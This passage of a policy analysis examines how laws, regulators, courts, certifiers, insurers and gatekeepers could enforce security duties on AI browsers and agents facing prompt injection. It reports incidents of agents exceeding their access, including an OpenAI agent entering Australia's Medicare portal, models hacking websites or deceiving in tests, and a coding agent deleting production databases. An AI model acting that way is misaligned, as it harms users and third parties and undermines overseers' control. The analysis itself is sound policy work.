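Products that include a browser may also avoid outside assessment. Under Article 7, a product doesn't become "important" just because it contains an important component. The April draft gives the example of a social media app that opens links in its own browser tab. ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser, but its main function is arguably not browsing. OpenAI might therefore be able to do its own assessment of the app, whereas it would have needed a notified body to assess Atlas, whose functions the app took over.

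| Product | Likely category | Can the maker assess it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Important, class I | No, under the current draft |
| An open-source AI browser | Important, class I | Yes, if the maker publishes the technical documentation |
| The Claude extension for Chrome | Probably ordinary, because Chrome displays the pages | Probably |
| ChatGPT's desktop app | Probably ordinary, if browsing isn't its main function | Probably |
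| Claude Code | Ordinary | Yes |

All these products must meet the same essential requirements, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company checks them before they go on sale. The Commission is preparing a second request for standards, for products outside the listed categories. It could cover coding agents and desktop assistants, although neither appears in the June minutes.

Makers that need a notified body may have to wait for one. Member states are due to have enough of these bodies by the end of 2026, but experts at the June meeting expected competition for the bodies' services to grow. Makers of ordinary products may also choose to ask for outside assessments.

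### The exception for open-source browsers

Makers of free and open-source software in class I can assess their own products without a harmonised standard if they publish the technical documentation when they put the product on the market. BrowserOS, the open-source browser in several of the security studies, could probably use this exception, and so could Firefox.

Chrome and Comet couldn't rely on the open-source exception just because they are built on Chromium, since the finished products are not open source. An open-source browser might lose the exception if its maker runs a closed AI service that counts as part of the product. The Act doesn't directly address that combination.

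The published documentation must include the maker's assessment of security risks, so outside researchers could see which attacks the maker had considered and what it had done about them. For AI browsers, that could be more useful to the public than a certificate based on confidential tests.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The Act prohibits selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model in Gray Swan's competition, so a literal reading of the Act could ban every AI browser.

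That reading is probably too strict. How the requirement applies depends on each product's risk assessment, and the Commission is unlikely to have described browsers with AI agents as a type of regulated product if the Act banned them all. Security specialists also usually use the term for a specific flaw that a maker can fix, rather than a general weakness of a technology.

The 3 July draft offers a more workable interpretation. In the notes, ETSI treats a known exploitable vulnerability as mitigated if technical or operational measures sufficiently prevent exploitation or make it less feasible. One example is a flaw in a component that handles only trusted data from the maker. That example doesn't apply to an AI browser, because its agent has to read text from strangers. But the browser's maker could argue that origin checks and limited account access leave an attacker little to gain.

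These notes come from a draft that now excludes AI browsers, and they don't bind authorities. In the April draft, an editor instructed the drafters never to interpret the Act in the standard.

The most sensible approach is to separate the general weakness from particular attacks. The maker would assess and limit the risk from models' tendency to follow hostile text. If a researcher reported a direct message that reliably made the agent steal emails, the maker would have to block that attack or contain its effects before putting a new version on the market. It couldn't excuse the flaw by pointing out that all language models have similar weaknesses. No authority will apply the requirement before December 2027, so this interpretation is untested.

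The Act will also require makers to have a policy for coordinating vulnerability disclosure with researchers and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. The vendors that declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits in 2026 would then find it harder to justify refusing.

### Agents that run in the cloud

The Act treats a cloud service as part of a product only if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the maker either designed the service's software or is responsible for its development. Sorena's *remote data processing solutions* cites the Act's example of a mobile app that relies on its maker's database or programming interface.

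OpenAI's cloud browser seems to meet this test when someone uses it through the ChatGPT desktop app. Someone who uses it through ChatGPT's website hasn't installed a product from OpenAI, and the Act doesn't generally cover stand-alone web services. The same remote browser could therefore be part of a regulated product for app users but not for website users. If both groups use the same servers, website users would still benefit from the security measures required for the app. A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security duties for many cloud companies, but it regulates how they manage their systems rather than how individual products behave.

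The boundary also depends on who develops the model. Google develops both Chrome and Gemini, so the Gemini service behind Chrome's agent probably counts as part of the browser. Comet can run on models from Anthropic or Google, and those services are probably not part of Comet if Perplexity only buys access to them. Perplexity would still have to consider the models in its risk assessment and choose its suppliers carefully. But it may know less about changes to those models than Google knows about changes to Gemini, which could make it harder to show that Comet still complies.

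### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, another EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including inputs designed to make a model err. This could cover prompt injection. But whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what it is intended for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so a general-purpose AI browser isn't high-risk simply because someone could use it for those tasks.

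The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act would probably both cover a company that sold a browser agent specifically to screen job applications. To avoid duplication, a high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. On either timetable, these duties would do little for people who use an ordinary AI browser.

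Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. These duties apply to the model's developer, so they don't require a browser maker to check whether its agent carries data between sites.

The European Commission has been preparing guidance on how the two laws fit together, including their security requirements, assessments and incident reports. As of June, it tentatively planned to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026.

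### Authorities, powers and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. They coordinate through a group chaired by Germany's BSI, which tested four browsers in 2019. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority is the vice-chair. Member states can't add their own security requirements as a condition of sale, but they can ask for more when buying products for public use.

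A national authority can demand a maker's documentation, test the product and order changes. If an AI browser poses a significant security risk and its maker doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the browser in its country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must take appropriate measures too. In exceptional cases, the Commission can order measures across the EU.

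Authorities can also act against a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant risk. That matters for AI browsers because someone could discover a serious new attack soon after a notified body certifies one.

These powers fill a gap in the existing browser security system, in which no body can withdraw a browser from use. An authority might order a maker to stop offering downloads or to turn off the agent with an update. This will usually take much longer than the browser makers' action against eMudhra, which began within hours.

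Article 64 sets three levels of maximum fine. For a company, each maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to meet the essential requirements or the maker's main duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Breaking various other duties, including the rules on assessment routes | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
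| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €5 million or 1% of turnover |

A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €2.5 billion for an insecure browser. If the company had done its own assessment of the browser when the Act required one by a notified body, the maximum fine for that breach would be €2 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for an insecure browser would exceed its annual turnover, but authorities have to take a company's size into account. Small companies also can't be fined for missing the 24-hour early-warning deadline.

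The fines don't compensate users. Someone who lost money because an agent followed a hostile instruction would have to bring a separate claim, for example under product liability law.

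## Which other regulators and courts could enforce security duties?

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act that sets security requirements for consumer software. American regulators rely on broader laws against misleading or harming consumers, and courts in many countries can make companies pay for the damage their products do. These laws already apply to AI browsers. But reasonable security for an agent has no agreed definition, so an enforcer has to argue what it means in each case.

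### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the US economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel group Wyndham that poor data security can be unfair.

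If a maker advertised its AI browser as immune to prompt injection, the FTC could prove the claim false with one working attack. Google and OpenAI warn users that some risk remains, so the FTC would probably have to show unfairness in a case against them. The maker could argue that the user could reasonably have avoided the harm by not approving the action. The FTC could answer with experiments like Yan's, in which people approved many actions they hadn't asked for.

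In January 2025 the FTC accused GoDaddy, a web hosting company, of failing to use multi-factor authentication, monitor for threats or secure connections to consumer data. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices*, the complaint also criticised how the company kept track of its computer assets. Intruders had broken in several times between 2019 and 2022. The FTC also alleged that GoDaddy had misled customers about complying with two international privacy frameworks.

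The FTC finalized the order in May 2025. The table lists some of its terms alongside what a similar order might require from the maker of an AI browser. Some details of the terms come from reports by the law firm Parker Poe (2025) and the security news site teiss.

| Term in the GoDaddy order | Possible equivalent for an AI browser |
|---|---|
| Run a comprehensive security programme | Assess the risk of prompt injection and limit what a fooled agent can do |
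| Use HTTPS for connections between programs | Check origins before the agent sends data to a site |
| Manage software updates formally | Install Chromium's security fixes promptly |
| Report theft of customer data within 10 days | Report thefts carried out through the agent |
| Hire an independent assessor for a first review and one every two years | Have outsiders test the agent, much more often than every two years |
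| Make no false claims about security or about meeting a standard-setter's programme | Don't advertise a certificate that covers only the company's management as proof that the agent is safe |

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and GoDaddy paid nothing. But the FTC can seek fines if a company later violates its order. ThaiCERT's *The FTC Accuses GoDaddy of Cybersecurity Failures Spanning Several Years* gives a maximum of $51,744 for each violation of the order, and FTC orders usually last 20 years.

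A written standard could make these orders easier to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order required a "reasonably designed" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. The GoDaddy order names specific measures, such as HTTPS. Without a standard for agents, the FTC would have to choose the measures itself or take them from research prototypes. If a standard existed, the FTC could also act against a company that falsely claimed to meet it, without having to prove how secure the product was.

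### The FTC's demands to AI companies

On 14 October 2026 the FTC ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents on security incidents and safeguards. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered privacy policies and marketing materials, which the FTC could use to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation dates back to the summer.

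The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't mean that either company broke the law.

The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Consumer protection law applies less clearly to these incidents than to an insecure browser, because the people affected may never have used the company's products. The White House separately addressed part of this problem earlier in October, when the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. Neither the investigation nor the reporting requirement obliges a browser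 maker to meet a particular level of resistance to prompt injection.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection laws, and many can seek fines for a first violation. California's unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could grow quickly for a browser with millions of users.

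Blackbaud, which makes fundraising software, paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia in 2023 over a 2020 data breach. The FTC's 2024 order over the same breach included no fine. A state settlement can therefore cost a company much more than a federal order for the same failures.

A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi notes that they relied on consumer protection laws. The states could bring a similar case against a company that exaggerated how safely its agent handles people's accounts, without waiting for a law on AI browsers.

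States can also write a technical rule into law. Since 2020, California has required reasonable security features in connected devices. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, a password unique to that device counts as reasonable. The law covers physical devices, not downloaded browsers. A legislature could treat an origin check or a working stop button the same way if a standard defined the feature precisely enough.

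Federal efforts to override state AI laws could discourage states from enforcing security duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and general laws against deceiving customers are harder to challenge than laws written for AI.

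### Product liability in the EU

People harmed by an insecure agent may get compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered, but not that the maker was careless.

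The directive covers only some kinds of damage, which matters a great deal for AI browsers.

| What the fooled agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes her family photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| Orders the wrong medicine, which makes her ill | Yes, for the injury |
| Sends her private emails to an attacker | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| Transfers money from her bank account | Probably not, because this is a purely financial loss |
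| Deletes files she uses only for work | No |

Most of the thefts researchers have demonstrated fall into the categories the directive leaves out. Victims would need another legal basis, such as a contract, national negligence law or EU data protection law, which allows claims for misuse of personal data.

Where the directive applies, a maker can't reduce its liability because a hacker exploited the defect, or exclude liability in its terms of service. So Google's warning that users are responsible for what Gemini does in Chrome wouldn't defeat a valid claim. Makers can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but prompt injection is too well known for this defence to work.

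The hardest question would be whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that follows one hostile instruction in a thousand might be defective, or it might be as safe as anyone can make it. Courts must consider relevant product safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could trigger this presumption.

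A harmonised standard for agents would give judges more specific rules to compare a browser against than the Act's general wording does. A claimant could check the browser against those rules instead of paying an expert to work out what they should have been. A maker that followed the standard could still be liable.

### Negligence

In the United States, a claimant suing for negligence usually has to show that the maker owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and many terms of service require disputes to go to private arbitration, so a user whose agent emptied her bank account could struggle with a negligence claim too.

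Courts accept industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the classic American example, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI browser makers likewise can't assume a weak safeguard is reasonable just because their competitors use it. A claimant could point to safer products, such as those in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests that didn't let the agent read frames from other sites.

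A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss. The law therefore helps to settle who is responsible for harm an agent causes, but it doesn't set a standard for how secure the agent must be.

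Some states reward companies for following security standards. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series. But these frameworks deal mainly with an organisation's own systems, so a similar law for AI browsers would need to refer to a product standard.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

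Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns a different duty, to get permission before sending an agent to someone else's website. Amazon sued in November 2025 because Comet's assistant shopped on its site for users without Amazon's consent. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The complaint also cited Comet's "well-documented security vulnerabilities" as a danger to Amazon's customers, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

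In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon, reasoning that Comet's assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The judge issued an injunction to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued, but it never took effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

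*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and an AI assistant is a tool, not a person. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accessed Amazon's servers, through her own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, a criminal law, could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent.

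The court limited its decision to access under these laws and the facts before it. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, including torts such as negligence. Different facts might also lead to a different result. For example, OpenAI's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so a court might decide that OpenAI, rather than the user, is accessing the site.

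The appeals court turned down another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

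Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers in a pop-up that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

Contract law could shift the risk to users. The August opinion notes that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms with customers. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that people could face legal claims for visiting a site in a way its terms forbid, although websites also need some power to keep out hostile software.

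A common format for identifying agents would settle one of Amazon's complaints, because Amazon could check whether a visitor was Muse or Comet. A security standard might also help websites distinguish dangerous agents from merely unwelcome ones. But it wouldn't oblige Amazon to admit an agent that met the standard, and winning this argument wouldn't make Comet more secure.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

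In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that it reached "public and non-public files". OpenAI disclosed the breach only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show the Australian government was also slow to act.

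Australia's data breach rules mainly require an organisation to report breaches of personal information that it holds. These rules work badly if the organisation hasn't noticed the intrusion and only the agent's developer has the evidence. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported on 24 September that the government had begun an urgent review of its AI laws. New laws from 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches by their own products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

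White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls. Parliament could pressure OpenAI, but a hearing can't establish whether such controls work. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that by November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

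The new regulator would need requirements to test agents against, which could include a fixed list of network destinations, a log the agent can't alter and a working shutdown. It would also have to decide when those requirements apply. If the Medicare agent was running in OpenAI's own tests, like the agents in the first incidents the company published, a standard for products on sale would not have covered it. A reporting rule could apply both to agents in testing and to products on sale.

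### The United Kingdom

No British authority has a clear duty to check AI browsers. Under the product security law that contains the password rule, the regulator can fine a maker up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But that law covers physical devices and exempts laptops and desktop computers, so it doesn't protect someone who downloads an AI browser to a laptop.

The Information Commissioner's Office can act when an organisation fails to keep personal data secure. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2025 the office fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over a 2023 breach that affected 6.6 million people. A browser maker that stores its users' chat histories has a similar duty to keep them secure. The law is less clear about data that stays on the user's computer until an attacker tricks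 an agent into sending it to them.

The Competition and Markets Authority handles misleading claims, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. This is a stronger immediate sanction than the FTC has. The UK AI Security Institute has the most relevant technical knowledge, but it evaluates models and cannot impose penalties. A British standard could let the institute develop tests and regulators rely on the results.

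### Government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy products that don't meet its security requirements. It can do this without a new law and before anyone is harmed. The NIAP browser profile and Germany's minimum browser standard already influence government purchases, and NIST's planned overlays could do the same for agents.

Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment to the government may owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over Justice Department allegations that it had sold agencies systems with software vulnerabilities and falsely represented that its software met ISO and NIST cybersecurity standards. Illumina denied the allegations. Without standards to refer to, a seller can promise only "good security", which is much harder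 to prove false.

The government can also weaken its purchasing rules without changing the law. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect a standard declaration of secure development from software suppliers, and let each agency decide what to ask for. Agencies may now choose requirements that suit AI agents better, but a supplier may face different demands from each agency.

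Security requirements for software that government agencies use can also protect consumers if the maker sells everyone the same product. They may do less for consumers if the maker builds a separate government edition or if agencies turn the agent off.

### Speed, reach and expertise

These enforcers differ most in when they can act and whom they can protect.

| Enforcer | Speed | Reach | Expertise |
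|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Slow: over two years between GoDaddy's last breach and the final order | Most companies that sell to American consumers | Experienced in data security, but with no agreed tests for agents |
| State attorneys general | Slow: about three years in the Blackbaud case | Residents of their own states, or most of the country if they join forces | Varies, and often depends on hired experts |
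| Courts hearing liability claims | Usually years, and only after harm | People with a kind of loss the law recognises | Judges depend on expert witnesses |
| UK regulators | Over two years in the Capita case | Depends on whether the problem involves personal data, a device or a misleading claim | Strong on data protection, with technical knowledge of AI in a separate institute |
| Government buyers | Fast, if the requirement is in the contract | Official users, and others who get the same product | Strong where agencies have laboratories or security specialists |

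A two-year investigation could outlast several versions of an agent's model, so an order would stay useful longer if it dealt with the software around the model.

The FTC probably has the best combination of reach and existing powers to protect American consumers. Government buyers can more easily require protections in advance. A standard would help courts and state authorities most, because they have the least expertise in testing agents. It would do much less to shorten the wait for a judgment or to help people whose losses the law doesn't cover.

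## What could private certifiers, insurers and gatekeepers enforce?

Google pushed Entrust out of the public certificate business without a court order. A few private bodies also have some power over agent makers. Certifiers can withhold a certificate, insurers can refuse cover, and stores, banks and payment networks can block an agent. They can act sooner than a regulator, but certifiers usually charge the companies they assess, and several gatekeepers sell their own agents.

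### Certificates and audit reports

A business that asks a vendor for proof of security may receive an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Of these, only AIUC-1 involves attacking the agent.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. The process is set out in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body of financial regulators, and in Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, by a company that sells security testing:

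1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify and hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor checks the vendor's controls, such as its policies, access settings and logs.
3. AIUC tests the agent itself, including with prompt injections.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate for 12 months.
5. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report assesses whether those controls worked over several months. The accountant might check, for example, that former employees lost their logins.

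| | Who pays and who tests | What it examines | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The vendor pays. An auditor checks controls and AIUC tests the agent. | Procedures and the product's behaviour | AIUC can withhold the certificate, but has published no procedure for a failed quarterly test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation pays an accredited certification body, which audits it | The organisation's procedures | The organisation must correct faults, or the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
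| SOC 2 | The vendor pays an accounting firm, which examines it | The organisation's controls | The report describes the failures, and customers decide what to do |

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Accountants already have a large market for SOC 2, so the offering could spread tests of agents much faster than a start-up could alone.

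### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements. Several overlap with the candidate requirements for AI browsers, but some of the protections users would notice most are optional.

| Protection | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Limiting the data an agent can reach, according to the task | Required |
| Blocking actions beyond the agent's authority | Required |
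| Logging what the agent does | Required |
| Outside tests with hostile instructions, every quarter | Required, with no maximum attack success rate |
| A person's approval for sensitive actions | Optional |
| A way for users to intervene while the agent works | Optional |
| A verifiable identity for each agent | Optional |
| Checking origins before data moves between websites | Not among the requirements |

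The missing pass mark makes certificates hard to compare. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Even if the platform passed them all, that would only put its failure rate below about 0.3%. The tests also covered hallucinations and content safety, so only some were injection attempts, and the evidence about injection is weaker.

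The certified products are mostly business tools. They include coding agents from Cursor (Moras, *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*) and Lovable (2026), audit software from Fieldguide (2026), and legal software from Harvey. None of these companies makes an AI browser for the general public. Consumers rarely send vendors security questionnaires, so browser makers have less reason to pay for a certificate.

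AIUC also warns financial institutions not to rely too heavily on a vendor's certificate, because an agent that is safe with the tools and permissions AIUC tested may be unsafe once a customer connects it to a payment system. AIUC's submission recommends reassessing an agent after any important change to its model, tools, memory or permissions.

### Who checks the certifier

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps clients close gaps before the audit, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), published by the auditing firm Schellman. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser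 also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC's own insurance business. That gives AIUC some reason to be strict, though perhaps less than their reply suggests. Mindgard explains that AIUC is an underwriting agent for a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on low losses. The insurer therefore has more to lose from a lax test than AIUC, which runs the test.

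Outside bodies check the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ANAB, an American accreditation body, examined Schellman's policies and procedures before approving it as a certifier, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. The process initially required companies to make their algorithms transparent, which Schellman's chief executive said few would ever want to do.

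Vendors can still choose a lenient examiner when examiners are accredited. SOC 2 has professional rules and peer review, yet the Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the system's credibility. The AICPA has since given peer reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also loses money if they get it wrong. This would improve security only if insurers knew which safeguards prevent losses.

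### What insurers cover

Insurers have enforced a specific safeguard before. As ransomware losses rose around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication from companies that wanted cyber insurance. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly claimed to use it. The customer soon agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could similarly ask whether a customer's agent can make payments without approval, and refuse claims if the answer was false.

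Insurers don't yet have enough claims data to know which questions matter. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, found that they have little history for pricing AI-driven losses. Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL sell cover for particular AI risks, such as false output, underperforming models or copyright claims. Recamara's *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (2026) reported that another insurer, CFC, had written AI explicitly into its intellectual property policy in September.

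Ordinary cyber insurance covers a wider range of losses, but most policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. A loss caused by an agent misusing access its owner gave it doesn't easily fit that description. The table applies the distinctions in Claims Journal to a business whose agent causes a loss.

| What happened | Would a cyber policy pay? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction made the agent send customer files to a criminal | Probably, because there was an attacker |
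| The agent exposed the files without an attacker, using access it had | Disputed |
| The agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision | Some insurers may say this isn't a cyber loss |
| A fault in one popular model hit thousands of businesses at once | Perhaps not in future, since some insurers are discussing exclusions |

The second kind of case has already happened. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026.

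Most cyber insurers have so far clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. This insurance covers injuries and property damage, among other things. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, aimed at claims arising from any use of AI. A company could therefore hold several policies and still have no cover for its agent's mistake.

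AIUC links insurance cover to testing. According to The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*, a policy from Lloyd's of London covers the customers of a certified agent if it fails in one of the ways that AIUC-1 is supposed to rule out. Such a policy is worth more to a customer than a certification badge, provided its limits and exclusions allow a realistic claim. But the product is for businesses. If an AI browser emails a user's private messages to a stranger, the browser maker's insurance pays her nothing unless she has a valid claim against the maker.

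### Stores and operating systems

Companies that run extension stores or make operating systems have the power most like the one browser makers hold over certificate issuers, because they can stop software from running on people's devices. Google can remove an extension from the Chrome Web Store and disable copies already installed. Anthropic's browser agent reaches Chrome users through that store, so removal would cut it off from most of them almost at once.

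In January 2019, Apple showed how quickly such a sanction can work. Facebook had used a certificate meant for its employees' apps to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal apps stopped working on its employees' iPhones. Apple restored the certificate after about a day. Apple could similarly block a desktop agent on Macs by revoking the developer's signing certificate, but this wouldn't work against a cloud agent that people use through a website.

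Stores don't always find the products they should remove. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass tracked extensions over almost three years. Those containing malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days, and those with known vulnerabilities for 1,248 days. An agent with a prompt injection flaw would probably be harder to spot than ordinary malware, since its code need not contain anything malicious.

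The companies with this power are also competitors. Google sells Gemini in Chrome, and both Apple and Microsoft have assistants built into their operating systems. If Google removed Anthropic's extension over a weakness that Gemini shared, users would lose a rival product and gain little security. No extension store can remove Gemini from Chrome, because it is part of the browser, which Google controls.

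Root programmes have a similar conflict, because Google both issues website certificates and judges other issuers. But those programmes rely on common requirements and public records, which do not exist for agents. Competition law offers a partial remedy. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant online platforms, to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses. Specifying this would make it harder for Google to exclude a rival without evidence of a security problem.

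### Banks and other websites

Websites can turn agents away without waiting for a standard. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, as Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Customers can still let some services read their account data through a separate connection. Bank of America is limiting agents until it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also announced a block.

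At least five large American banks were blocking outside agents by October, according to *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026). The brokerage Charles Schwab stopped Meta's Muse from moving money. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes the restrictions to security concerns. Albu notes that banks also have a financial reason, because they profit from money customers leave in low-interest accounts and an agent could move it somewhere that pays more.

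Citigroup's read-only connection limits a service in much the same way as the access tokens NIST recommends. A complete block protects the account more thoroughly, but customers lose the agent's help, and the block excludes secure agents along with insecure ones.

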